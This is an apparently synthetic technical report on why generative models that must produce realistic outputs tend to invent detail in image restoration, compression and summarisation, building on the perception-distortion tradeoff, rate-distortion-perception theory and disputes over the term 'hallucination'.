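# Must realistic generative models fabricate detail, and what follows for AI-produced evidence

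## Reconstruction, realism, fidelity and fabrication defined

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples to produce new images, sounds or text of the same kind. People use these programs to invent material for films or stories. They also use them to sharpen photographs, get usable pictures from shortened hospital scans, and turn an hour of talk into a page of minutes. In these later uses, the output should match a particular real thing, but the record of that thing is nearly always incomplete. The program fills the gaps from what it has learned about photographs, bodies or meetings in general. A sharp and complete result can therefore contain parts that no camera, scanner or microphone recorded.

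### From source to reconstruction

A security camera films a car's number plate at night from across a road. The plate is the source, the real thing that any later output should represent. Distance, movement and file compression reduce it to a few grey smudges, which are the observation, all that the camera recorded. The process that turns source into observation is the forward model. An enhancement program then turns the smudges into an image of the plate with every character legible, which is a reconstruction.

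The same chain applies to a meeting summary. The source is what people said and decided. The microphone, overlapping voices and speech-recognition software make up the forward model, and the transcript, with its gaps and misheard names, is the observation. The reconstruction is the summary that a language model (a program that generates text) writes from the transcript.

Mathematicians call the task of working back from observation to source an inverse problem. Daras, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems*, write the general case as

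$$y = A(x) + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ is the source, $y$ the observation, and $A$ the blurring, cropping or compression that came between them. Nobody can write down $A$ for a meeting, so for text the formula is only an analogy, though a serviceable one.

Most of the difficulty comes from $A$, which usually outputs fewer numbers than it takes in. In one test in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026), $A$ shrank pictures of handwritten digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12, reducing 784 numbers to 144. Different sources can then produce the same observation, or observations so close that noise hides the difference. The feasible set of an observation is the set of all realistic sources that could have produced it. A reconstruction is consistent if applying the forward model to it reproduces the observation to within the noise. Every member of the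 feasible set passes that check, so consistency can expose a bad reconstruction but cannot distinguish the true source from the rest of the set.

### A digit that is either a 3 or an 8

Suppose one character on the plate is so blurred that a 3 and an 8 would look identical. In this setting, the character is always one of the two, and it is a 3 in 70% of cases.

The prior, $p(x)$, is how probable each possible source is before anyone looks at the observation: 0.7 for the 3 and 0.3 for the 8. The posterior, $p(x \mid y)$, is how probable each one is once the observation is known. Bayes' rule connects them:

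$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$$

The middle term, $p(y \mid x)$, is the probability that source $x$ would have produced observation $y$. A 3 and an 8 were equally likely to produce this smudge, so the posterior stays at the prior values of 0.7 and 0.3. A slightly better photograph might have moved the posterior to 0.99 and 0.01.

One option for a program faced with the smudge is to return the posterior mean, $\hat{x} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y]$, the average of all possible sources weighted by their posterior probabilities. The strokes that a 3 and an 8 share are then black, and those found only in the 8 are 30% grey. This output has the lowest possible mean squared error (the squared difference between output and source, averaged over many cases), so programs trained to minimise that error tend towards it. But no car carries such a partly grey character. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*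 (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) applies the posterior mean to handwritten digits under heavy noise and obtains blurry shapes unlike anything in the collection the digits came from.

The program can also return the most probable answer, $\hat{x} = \arg\max_x p(x \mid y)$, which here is a crisp "3" every time. Or it can draw an answer at random, $\hat{x} \sim p(x \mid y)$, printing a 3 with probability 0.7 and an 8 with probability 0.3. This is called posterior sampling. Many recent image-restoration methods aim to do it using diffusion models, which start from random noise and clean it up step by step. Each draw is crisp, and over many plates the proportion of 3s and 8s is correct, but chance alone decides which digit each plate gets.

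A program can instead report the posterior itself, such as "70% likely to be a 3, 30% likely to be an 8". This is harder for a whole picture than for one character, because the feasible set may be enormous. *Hierarchical Uncertainty Exploration via Feedforward Posterior Trees* (Nehme, Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2024) presents a network that does a version of this. Given a photograph of a face with the mouth missing, it returns a branching set of candidates (larger or smaller lips, mouth open or closed), each with a probability. These probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated: among all the characters that a program marks as 70% likely to be a 3, about 70% should be 3s. A program can also abstain, leaving the character blank or marking it as unreadable.

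The same options apply to the meeting, except that averaging does not produce blur. Suppose the audio drops out over a figure, and the finance director approved either 30,000 or 80,000, with the same odds of 70 to 30. A summary can state 30,000, pick one figure at random, give both with their odds, or write "inaudible". The weighted average is 45,000, a precise figure that the director cannot have approved. The textual counterpart of blur is a vague phrase such as "a five-figure sum". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast between answering a question about a date with "September 30" and answering "Sometime in autumn".

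### Realism and fidelity

Realism is how hard it is to tell a method's outputs from real examples. Blau and Michaeli, who like most of the imaging literature call it perceptual quality, tie it to a guessing game. A judge sees an image that is either real or the work of the program and has to say which. The best possible judge succeeds with probability

$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{TV}(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$$

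where $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, measures how far the make-up of the program's outputs departs from the make-up of real images. It runs from 0, when the two are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. At 0 the judge might as well toss a coin, and realism is perfect.

That formula does not include the individual source, which matters only for fidelity, or how close a reconstruction comes to its own source. Distortion measures the lack of fidelity as the average of some difference $\Delta(x, \hat{x})$ that is zero when source and reconstruction agree. To show how much realism and fidelity can differ, Blau and Michaeli imagine a program that ignores the observation and returns a real photograph chosen at random. Its outputs are perfectly realistic, because they are real photographs, but wholly unfaithful. The same would be true of an enhancement program that replaced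 every smudged license plate with a real plate from some other car.

On this definition, realism is a property of a method's whole output, so it cannot be judged from one image. The grey mixture is visibly unrealistic. A single "3" looks real, but a judge who knows that 30% of real characters are 8s could notice, over many outputs, that the program never prints one. The digit experiment showed the effect on a larger scale. About one image in eleven in the collection was a blank square. Because the blanks were all alike while the handwritten digits varied, "blank" tended to become the single most probable answer under heavy noise, and the most-probable-answer method filled its page with blank squares. Posterior sampling avoids both the unrealistic mixtures and the skewed proportions, but it loses some fidelity, by an amount that Blau and Michaeli's theorem on the trade-off between realism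 and fidelity makes exact.

### Fabrication, omission, noise and forgery

A fabrication is a specific, plausible detail in the output that is not in the source. If the plate really had a 3, a reconstruction with an 8 contains a fabrication. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes realistic-looking details that do not exist in the true image, though a proof needs a more formal definition.

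An omission is a detail of the source that the output leaves out or smooths away. The grey mixture is an omission because it loses the character without showing a wrong one. Summarizing consists mostly of leaving things out, so an omission in a summary is a fault only when the missing item mattered. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025), in *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging*, consider programs that replace a real lesion with normal-looking tissue. They classify this as general error, outside their term for invented content. By the definition above, it is both an omission and a fabrication, because the image leaves out the lesion and shows healthy tissue that the patient does not have at that spot.

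Noise and ordinary artifacts also depart from the source, but they are easier to recognise than fabricated detail. A fabricated lesion, for example, has no visible sign that it is an error. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) lists familiar artifacts in medical scans, such as streaks, shading, and traces of implants or patient movement, and observes that medical professionals can often recognise these as imaging errors rather than parts of the body.

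In this report, "fabrication" does not imply an intent to deceive, as it does in everyday English. Forgery does involve that intent and is a separate subject. Someone who makes a deepfake wants the picture to depart from events. The people who train a restoration program want its output to stay close to events, but false detail appears anyway.

### The dispute over "hallucination"

Most of the technical literature calls these invented details hallucinations. In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) trace an early, positive use of the word to computer vision in 2000, when it described a program adding pixels that made a coarse image more useful. Later researchers applied it to errors, such as objects that a captioning program reported but the picture did not contain. Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases, found 333 records that defined the term, and concluded that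 it had no consistent definition. They also report two objections from psychiatry, that a program has no senses to be deceived and that the metaphor adds to the stigma of mental illness. They favour replacements including "fabrication".

The disagreements affect which errors count as hallucinations. In medical imaging, Xia and colleagues found that some authors count only added structures, while others also count removed ones. Some require the false content to look real, others include dream-like nonsense, and some include errors made by conventional reconstruction software that involves no AI. In language research, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors surveyed, 23 said that hallucination should be kept separate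 from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. If a model answers "perhaps a 3, I am not sure" and is wrong, that is a hallucination under some of these papers' definitions but not others.

People can disagree about what counts as hallucination even after examining the same examples closely. In *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025), two experts marked the hallucinated regions in 50 restored images, and their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results of *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a contest in detecting hallucinated text, also suggest that hallucination comes in degrees and that people draw the line in different places. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things, and comparing them means little until someone has checked what each one measures.

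In work on language, the deepest disagreement is over what the output must be consistent with. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model is given a text saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply contradicts the text but agrees with the world. It would count as a hallucination under the definition that *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls standard, content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", but not under a definition based on facts.

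In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied hallucination in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misused material in the article, as when a summary called the candidate Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", and extrinsic if it added material that the article did not support. One summary of the same article dated the election to 2016, which was correct but was not in the text. Maynez and colleagues considered such additions acceptable if true.

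Later authors kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changed their meanings. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that disagrees with the model's training data. A model whose training stopped in 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics is therefore out of date but not hallucinating. If a document puts the 2024 games on Mars and the model, asked what the document says, answers "Paris", the answer is a hallucination even though the games were in Paris. *HalluGen* applies the terms to images, where an intrinsic hallucination fails the consistency check and an extrinsic one passes it. An 8 printed in place of the blurred 3 would be extrinsic in that sense, so comparing it with the blurred image would not reveal the error.

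Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation should state which reference counts as true and what prevails when references conflict. We already have to do the first to apply the definition of fabrication, because it depends on the source. If a summary is supposed to represent the article, "2016" is a fabrication even though it is true, but it is correct if the summary is supposed to represent the election. The choice is easy for minutes, which are supposed to represent the meeting, so adding a true statement that nobody made there still makes them a false record.

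With the source fixed, the two outputs for the blurred digit that could pass for a real character, the constant "3" and the random draw, can also put a wrong digit on the plate. The grey mixture and the answer "3 or 8, 70 to 30" do not give a wrong digit, but neither could pass for a real character. Does requiring realism force a model to invent detail, and if so, how much and how often?

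## The theorem that realism and fidelity trade off

At a computer-vision conference in 2018, Blau and Michaeli presented a theorem that partly answers this question. It limits how faithful a program can be, on average, if its outputs must pass for real images. The limit applies to every possible program, regardless of its design or how much data it was trained on.

### The perception-distortion function

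In the theorem's set-up, a source image $x$ is drawn from the distribution of real images, $p_X$, and the program receives only the observation $y$. The program may follow a fixed rule or make random choices, so it is fully described by $p_{\hat{X} \mid Y}$, the probability of each output given each observation.

Two numbers summarise how the program performs: its average distortion $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})]$, and the distance $d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$ between the make-up of real images and that of its outputs. That distance can be the total variation distance, which sets the best judge's score in the real-or-fake game, or one of several others. Blau and Michaeli then define the perception-distortion function:

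$$P(D) = \min_{p_{\hat{X} \mid Y}} d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})] \le D$$

$P(D)$ is the smallest departure from realism that a program can achieve if its average distortion is at most $D$. On a graph with distortion on the horizontal axis and lack of realism on the vertical axis, no program's results can lie below and to the left of the curve.

The curve never rises as $D$ grows, because any program that meets a strict limit on distortion also meets a looser one. It is also convex, meaning that between any two of its points it never goes above the straight line joining them. Suppose a weighted coin toss decides, for each image, which of two programs on the curve to run. The average distortion of this mixed program is the weighted average of the two programs' distortions. Its outputs are a blend of theirs, and under total variation and most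 of the usual distances, a blend is no farther from the real images than the weighted average of the two programs' distances. The best program at that level of distortion does at least as well as the mixed one, so the curve is on or below the line.

Neither argument relies on any property of $\Delta$, so both hold for every distortion measure. This mattered in 2018 because engineers had noticed that the best-looking restorations often scored badly on error measures, and many blamed the measures and looked for better ones.

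A curve that never rises could still be flat, in which case realism and fidelity would not trade off. This happens when the degradation is invertible, meaning that each observation could have come from only one source. A program can then recover every source exactly, so its distortion is zero and its outputs are the real images.

When the degradation is not invertible, a distortion measure can still happen to involve no trade-off with realism. Suppose that a source is −1, 0 or 1, that −1 and 1 are equally common, and that noise of variance 1 obscures the value. If zeros never occur, a program that returns the most probable value makes the fewest mistakes and is also perfectly realistic, since it returns −1 and 1 equally often. If zeros do occur but are less than about 60% as common as 1s, the same program never returns a zero, so its outputs no longer have the same distribution as the sources.

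Blau and Michaeli proved that such a coincidence cannot hold under every small change in the setting. The answer with the lowest distortion depends only on the posterior for the given observation. If some observations become more frequent, the distributions of sources and outputs both change, and they stay equal under every such change only if the program samples from the posterior. But a posterior sampler gives different answers to the same observation. It can achieve the lowest distortion only if all those answers are equally good, and then a program that always returned the same one would do as well. When several programs tie for the lowest distortion, at least one of them is unrealistic, so minimising distortion cannot guarantee realism under any distortion measure.

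### What realism costs for the blurred digit

Suppose the character that is a 3 in 70% of cases and an 8 in 30% is coded as 0 for a 3 and 1 for an 8. The posterior mean is then 0.3, the grey mixture. It misses a 3 by 0.3 and an 8 by 0.7, so its mean squared error is $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. A program that always prints "3" is off by 1 in the 30% of cases where the character is an 8, so its mean squared error is 0.30. A random draw from the posterior is off by 1 when a 3 comes out as an 8 or an 8 as a 3, so its mean squared error is $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$.

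| Output | Mean squared error | Wrong digits | Best judge's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey mixture | 0.21 | no digit given | 100% |
| Always "3" | 0.30 | 30% | 65% |
| Random draw, 70 to 30 | 0.42 | 42% | 50% |

The random draw is the only perfectly realistic option in the table, and its squared error is twice the minimum. It produces the right share of 8s across the plates as a group, but it gets twelve more digits wrong per hundred plates than always printing "3" does. That makes it a worse choice for anyone who wants to know what one particular plate says.

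The digit example also illustrates convexity. If a program prints "3" for 70% of the smudges and the grey mixture for the rest, its squared error is 0.273 and the best judge succeeds 65% of the time instead of 100%. Lowering the judge's success rate by those first 35 points adds 0.063 to the squared error, while removing the last 15 points adds another 0.147. The last steps towards perfect realism add the most error. By the same geometry, a program that is already very accurate has to give up a lot of realism to become slightly more accurate.

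### At most double the squared error

The doubling in the table is an instance of a general bound. Write $m$ for the posterior mean given the observation. The true source is $m$ plus some deviation $e$, and a posterior sample is $m$ plus some other deviation $e'$. Given the observation, $e$ and $e'$ are independent, average to zero and have the same spread. The squared difference between source and sample is therefore, on average,

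$$\mathbb{E}\|e - e'\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|e\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|e'\|^2 = 2\,D_{\min}$$

where $D_{\min}$ is the error of the posterior mean, the smallest that any program can achieve. The outputs are also perfectly realistic. Observations arrive as often as they do in reality, and each output comes from the matching posterior, so over many cases the outputs reproduce the prior. Perfect realism therefore never has to cost more than twice the minimum squared error.

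Engineers usually report squared error as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. A higher PSNR is better, and doubling the squared error lowers it by 3 decibels. The proof applies only to squared error, but the trade-off exists whichever measure of error is used.

Posterior sampling shows that doubling is enough, but a better method might pay less. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact price for one way of measuring realism, the Wasserstein-2 distance. Imagine altering a program's outputs until, as a collection, they match the real images. The Wasserstein-2 distance is the square root of the smallest average squared alteration that achieves this. With $P$ as the permitted distance, the lowest possible squared error is

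$$D(P) = D^* + \big[\max(0,\; P^* - P)\big]^2$$

Here $D^*$ is the error of the posterior mean, and $P^*$ is the distance between the collection of posterior means and the collection of real images. These two numbers determine the whole curve for any source and any forward model.

The formula comes from splitting any program's squared error into two parts, $D^*$ and the average squared distance between the program's output and the posterior mean. The posterior mean is a distance $P^*$ from the real images, so outputs within $P$ of them must be at least $P^* - P$ from the posterior mean, which adds at least $(P^* - P)^2$ to the error. The shortest route from the posterior mean to the real images is a straight line, so a program can reach any point on the curve by taking a weighted average of the posterior mean and the output of the most accurate program that is perfectly realistic.

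Perfect realism adds $(P^*)^2$ to the error, and $(P^*)^2$ is never larger than $D^*$, which gives the factor of two again. Freirich and colleagues show that the full doubling is unavoidable when some parts of the source are perfectly recoverable and the rest are completely lost. The blurred digit is such a case, because the smudge gives no information about which of the two characters produced it. The researchers think that few practical problems divide so cleanly, and that posterior sampling usually gives up more accuracy than realism requires.

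A single number with added noise shows how much less error a realistic estimate can have than posterior sampling. Let the source $X$ follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the observation be $Y = X + N$, where the noise $N$ also has variance 1. The posterior mean is $Y/2$, with a squared error of 0.5. These estimates vary less than the sources, with a variance of 0.5 instead of 1. Multiplying each by $\sqrt{2}$ corrects this, so the outputs follow the same bell curve as the sources, and the squared error rises to $2 - \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.586. Posterior sampling is just as realistic but has a squared error of 1.0. Realism therefore requires only 17% more error than the minimum in this example, while posterior sampling has 100% more.

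The increase in error depends on how noisy the observation is. If the noise variance falls to 0.1, perfect realism raises the error about 2% above the minimum. If the variance rises to 99, the increase is 82%, close to the full doubling.

The rescaled estimate also contains no random element. It exaggerates what the observation suggests by a fixed factor. Rescaling stops working when the observation has fewer numbers than the source, as with a shrunken image. In that case, for bell-curve sources, the linear estimators that Freirich and colleagues derive have to add random noise that resembles the missing part of the source but is independent of the actual source. This noise is close to fabricated detail in the ordinary sense, although "fabrication" is not a term in any of the theorems so far.

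The choice of distance matters more than you would guess from the formula. For the digit, a program halfway along the Wasserstein-2 curve prints the strokes peculiar to an 8 at either 15% or 65% grey. By that distance, it is half as unrealistic as the posterior mean. But the best judge in the real-or-fake game would still catch every output, because each is partly grey.

### Tests of real programs

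Blau and Michaeli tested 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold on a standard set of pictures. They scored realism with NIQE, a formula that estimates how natural a picture looks without using the original, and scored distortion in six ways, from pixel error to differences in what a neural network detects. On all six distortion measures, no program was both highly faithful and highly realistic. Among the programs that came closest, the more realistic ones had greater distortion. The most realistic programs had nearly double the mean squared error of the most accurate. The tradeoff tended to be weaker for distortion measures that respond to an image's content.

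These programs are now mainly of historical interest, and the empty corner was never strong evidence by itself, because it would also be empty if nobody had yet built a good enough program. NIQE also scores pictures one at a time, whereas the theorem concerns whole collections. Freirich and colleagues came closer to testing the theory. They compared 12 programs by the statistics of 1.6 million small patches and drew the curve their formula predicts, and no program fell below it. Blending the outputs of two of the programs, one accurate and one realistic, came nearer to the curve than the other programs did.

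To draw that curve, they had to treat the most accurate of the 12 programs as the most accurate possible. Such assumptions soon become outdated. *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4)* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best PSNR in an annual contest to restore photographs shrunk to a quarter of their width and height rose from 31.94 decibels in 2024 to 33.46 in 2025. *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 33.73 for 2026. Squared error thus fell by roughly a third in two years. The theorem guarantees that some combinations of accuracy and realism are unattainable, but experiments can only show that these lie beyond what programs have achieved so far.

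Since 2025 the organisers have ranked entries separately for fidelity and for realism. In the first year, the realism winner came last of the 24 ranked teams on fidelity, scoring 22.53 decibels, with about 12 times the squared error of the fidelity winner. Given the accuracy that the fidelity winner achieved, a perfect posterior sampler would have scored about 30 decibels. The realism winner therefore lost far more fidelity than the theorem requires, perhaps because the contest's realism score measures something other than realism in the theorem's sense.

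The 2026 results strengthen that suspicion. One team, SamsungAICamera, won both rankings, while the next eight teams on realism all scored between 21.8 and 25.7 decibels for fidelity. This double win does not count against the theorem, because a program can evidently do well on the realism score without its output becoming harder to tell from reality. The score adds up six automatic measures. Two of them compare the output with the original, and none measures the distance between the outputs and real photographs as collections. The winning team had trained its program on all six measures, and some of its rivals had trained theirs on several. One rival, HONORAICamera, reported that training on one of the measures raised its score but could add false textures, and that the pictures looked more natural without it.

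### Choosing a point on the curve at run time

Until recently, changing the balance between realism and fidelity usually meant training another program. Blau and Michaeli trained a series of networks on the noisy handwritten digits, with increasing weight on realism, and the outputs went gradually from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. Newer methods let the user set the balance each time the program runs. *One-Step Flow for Image Super-Resolution with Tunable Fidelity-Realism Trade-offs* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an image enlarger that produces its picture in a single step and has a setting for this balance.

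Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models*, use an existing diffusion model to adjust the balance between realism and fidelity. Their method first finds the most probable reconstruction, as a stand-in for the posterior mean. It then adds a chosen amount of noise to that picture and removes it by approximate posterior sampling. Adding no noise leaves the smooth first picture unchanged, while adding the maximum makes the method equivalent to ordinary posterior sampling. On 100 photographs of faces, the method came closer to combining high fidelity with high realism than the earlier adjustable methods in the comparison.

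It did less well on everyday photographs with half the pixels missing and only light noise. Adding a lot of noise lowered the PSNR from 28.1 to 27.2 decibels and also made the pictures less realistic. Zhang and colleagues point out that light noise leaves a narrow posterior, so realism and fidelity nearly coincide. That explains why the tradeoff was small, but not why realism got worse. A more likely cause is errors in the approximate sampler, which they list among the method's limitations.

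In *Flow Map Denoisers*, Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026) train a single network with an adjustable setting for the tradeoff between fidelity and realism. At one end, the network returns an approximation to the posterior mean, and at the other, it turns the noisy input into something that looks like a real image. They prove that the ideal version of the network follows the optimal tradeoff curve exactly for bell-curve sources that vary equally in every direction. For photographs, they have only experiments. On animal pictures with 90% of the pixels missing, moving from the first end to the second made the outputs, as a collection, much closer to real pictures but increased squared error by about 50% (1.8 decibels).

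Zilberstein and colleagues found that, as the theory predicts, the range of the setting widened when the noise increased. But when the task was to fill a large missing square, realism stopped improving smoothly near the far end of the range.

With different choices of these settings, two people can run the same program on the same observation and get a smooth face or a sharply detailed one, even though both had the same information about the person.

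### Compression, where the encoder chooses what to keep

A restoration program has to accept whatever the camera happened to record. In compression, the encoder (the program that makes the file) starts from the complete source, and its designers can decide which details to spend bits on. Blau and Michaeli extended their theory to this case in 2019 by adding a third quantity, the rate $R$, which is the number of bits available. The rate-distortion-perception function is the lowest distortion achievable at a given rate and a given level of realism:

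$$D(R,P) = \inf_{p_{\hat{X} \mid X}} \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})] \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(X;\hat{X}) \le R, \quad d(p_X,p_{\hat{X}}) \le P$$

The mutual information $I(X;\hat{X})$ is the number of bits of information about the source that the reconstruction contains. Without the limit on realism, the formula reduces to Claude Shannon's formula for ordinary compression.

For a bell-curve source of variance 1, with squared error and Wasserstein-2 realism, the function gives a minimum error of 0.5 at half a bit per value, rising to 0.586 if realism must be perfect. These figures match the noisy example because an observation with equal signal and noise also carries half a bit about its source. At one bit the two errors are 0.25 and 0.268, and at two bits they are almost equal. Using more bits therefore reduces both the error and the amount that perfect realism adds to it.

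*An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) summarizes what researchers have since proved. A central question was whether real encoders and decoders can reach the limit, and whether they need shared randomness, a list of random numbers that sender and receiver both hold. The answer depends on the kind of realism required. If each value only has to follow the right distribution on its own, they can reach the limit without shared randomness. If realism can be even slightly imperfect, neither side needs to make random choices.

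A stricter requirement is that the whole sequence of values be distributed like a real one. If the encoder and decoder share no randomness, perfect realism then exactly doubles the minimum squared error, and a conventional encoder followed by posterior sampling achieves this. With unlimited shared randomness, the error drops back to its value under the weaker requirement. For the bell-curve source at half a bit, the error is 1.0 without shared randomness and 0.586 with it.

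For bell-curve sources, one encoder works for every balance of realism and fidelity, so the sender can compress a file once and let the recipient choose the balance. This is approximately true for other sources. Bell-curve sources are also the worst case when fidelity is measured by squared error and realism by Wasserstein-2 distance, because no other source with the same variance has a higher limit.

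Requiring realism also changes which details survive. An ordinary encoder with too few bits drops the weakest components of a signal, which in a picture are often the fine detail. When the output must be realistic, the best encoder for bell-curve sources gives some bits to every component. Compression therefore has an advantage over restoration, because its designers can preserve a little of the true detail, leaving the decoder less to make up.

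Chen and Khisti know of a complete formula for whole sequences only under squared error and Wasserstein-2 realism, and they say that computing the function efficiently for general sources needs a lot more work. If a video decoder has to make all the frames so far look real together, motion is more consistent, but an early mistake carries over into later frames. A viewer who trusts a detail because it stays put for several seconds could therefore be looking at one repeated error. If each frame only has to look real separately, later frames can correct an early mistake.

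### A single measure for both aims

Qiu, Wagner and colleagues (2023) doubt that fidelity and realism should be separate quantities. In *Wasserstein Distortion*, they argue that both are meant to measure the differences a person would notice. They base their measure on a model of human vision in which the eye takes in fine detail at the centre of gaze. Towards the edge of view, the brain keeps only summary statistics over wide areas, enough to register gravel but not the position of each stone.

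At each point, the measure collects visual features from the surrounding area in each image, giving less weight to features farther away, and computes the Wasserstein distance between the two collections. The total distortion is the average of these distances over all points. A single number, the pooling width, sets the size of each area. At zero width, the measure compares the images point by point and so captures fidelity. At very large widths, it compares only overall texture, so two different patches of the same gravel count as almost identical.

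Qiu and colleagues also prove that the distortion between two different images is never zero at any finite width, provided the weights are suitable and the features lose no information. If every position in an area is instead weighted equally, the distortion between the repeating patterns a, b, c, a, b, c and b, c, a, b, c, a can be zero. In their experiments, they started with random pixels and adjusted them to reduce the distortion from a reference picture. The resulting textures copied the reference faithfully at one spot and gradually changed into a new example of the same texture farther away.

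The pooling width can vary across an image, which could be useful for a restoration program. Someone enhancing a number plate could demand exactness on the characters and accept any plausible tarmac around them. The theorem still applies, because the new measure is one more choice of $\Delta$ and the theorem covers every choice. The pooling width changes which departures from the source count as errors. With a large width, an invented stone in the tarmac adds almost nothing to the measured error, so somebody has to decide beforehand that the stones do not matter.

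### Average error and invented objects

The whole theory has this difficulty, because none of its formulas contains a term for an invented object. Distortion combines every difference between source and output into one number, whether the difference is a slight brightness error everywhere, a missing lesion or a false one, and a small object hardly affects the total. If a restoration of a million pixels is perfect except for one spot, ten pixels by ten, that is white where the source was black, its PSNR is 40 decibels, well above the 33.73 that won the 2026 contest. If that spot is a tumour on a scan or a weapon in someone's hand, the score is useless for judging whether the picture is safe to rely on.

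Realism and fabrication are also less closely linked than the trade-off might suggest. The rescaled estimate in the bell-curve example is perfectly realistic, but it exaggerates rather than fabricates. The program that always prints "3" is less realistic than the random draw but puts fewer false digits on the blurred plates.

Both quantities are also averages over many cases. If one plate in ten is blurred and the rest are clear, posterior sampling gets 4.2% of all plates wrong. This average is misleading about every individual plate, because the risk is 42% for a blurred plate and zero for a clear one. Judging a single reconstruction requires other measures, such as the uncertainty left in the posterior or the differences among the members of the feasible set.

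## From average error to invented detail

Two lines of research have tried to measure something closer to invented detail than average error. Cohen and colleagues measure how widely a program's errors scatter, and prove that realism makes them scatter more. Another group of mathematicians works out which details could be added to or removed from a source without changing the observation, because a program has to guess those details.

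### The spread of a program's errors

Cohen and colleagues measure spread with entropy. For a quantity $X$ whose values have probability density $p$, the entropy is $h(X) = -\int p(x)\log p(x)\,dx$. It is low when the values crowd together and high when they scatter. They convert it into entropy power,

$$N(X) = \frac{1}{2\pi e}\,e^{2h(X)/d}$$

where $d$ is how many numbers make up $X$. For a single number that follows a bell curve, the entropy power is simply the variance. For any other single number, it is the variance of the bell curve with the same entropy.

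The inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem is $N(X \mid Y)$, the entropy power of the source given the observation. It depends only on the sources and the forward model, so no program can reduce it. The uncertainty of a particular program is the entropy power of its error, $N(\hat{X}-X \mid Y)$. Cohen and colleagues look for the lowest uncertainty among programs that depart from perfect realism by at most $P$:

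$$U(P) = \min_{p_{\hat{X} \mid Y}} N(\hat{X}-X \mid Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(X,\hat{X} \mid Y) \le P$$

Here $D$ is a divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It compares the program's output distribution with the posterior for each observation, and the results are averaged over observations.

The proof for perfect realism is short. Given the observation, the source and the output are independent, because the program has no other information about the source. The entropy power inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that the sum or difference of two independent quantities has at least as much entropy power as the two have together. Therefore

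$$N(\hat{X}-X \mid Y) \;\ge\; N(\hat{X} \mid Y) + N(X \mid Y)$$

If the program is perfectly realistic, then given the observation, its output has the same distribution as the source. Both terms on the right then equal the inherent uncertainty, so the program's uncertainty is at least twice the inherent uncertainty.

The entropy power exactly doubles for bell curves and can more than double for other shapes. Suppose an observation leaves a number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The number's entropy power is 0.059, while the difference between it and an independent random guess drawn the same way has an entropy power of 0.159, or 2.7 times as much. The squared error only doubles, from 0.083 to 0.167. Perfect realism never has to more than double the squared error, but Cohen and colleagues' kind of realism always at least doubles the entropy power.

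A program that is not quite realistic can have less uncertainty. With one common divergence (the Rényi divergence of order one half), the lower limit is the inherent uncertainty multiplied by

$$\eta(P) = 2e^{2P/d} - \sqrt{\left(2e^{2P/d}-1\right)^2-1}$$

This multiplier falls from 2 at $P = 0$ towards 1 as $P$ grows. Because $P$ is always divided by $d$, the same departure from realism lowers the uncertainty less in a larger picture. At $P = 1$, the multiplier is 1.04 for a single number, 1.75 for a hundred numbers and 1.997 for a million. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff is more severe in high dimensions.

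I would put less weight on that conclusion than they do, since it depends on holding the total divergence fixed.

At $P = 1$, the best possible judge, comparing outputs with real sources for a given observation, is right between 70% and 90% of the time, whatever the size of the picture. To keep the judge's accuracy that low over a million pixels, a program has to be almost perfect in every pixel. If each pixel independently diverges from realism by 0.1, the divergences add up to 100,000, while the multiplier is 1.40, the same as for a single pixel. The best possible judge would reject such a picture at once, though a person might accept it.

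### Realism judged against each observation

The judge in Blau and Michaeli's guessing game sees only an image, but Cohen and colleagues' judge also sees the observation it came from, and this changes which programs pass. A judge who sees the smudge beside the restored digit can check whether this kind of smudge is restored to 3s and 8s in the right proportions. Only a posterior sampler passes perfectly, so the doubling theorem describes how much error posterior sampling adds.

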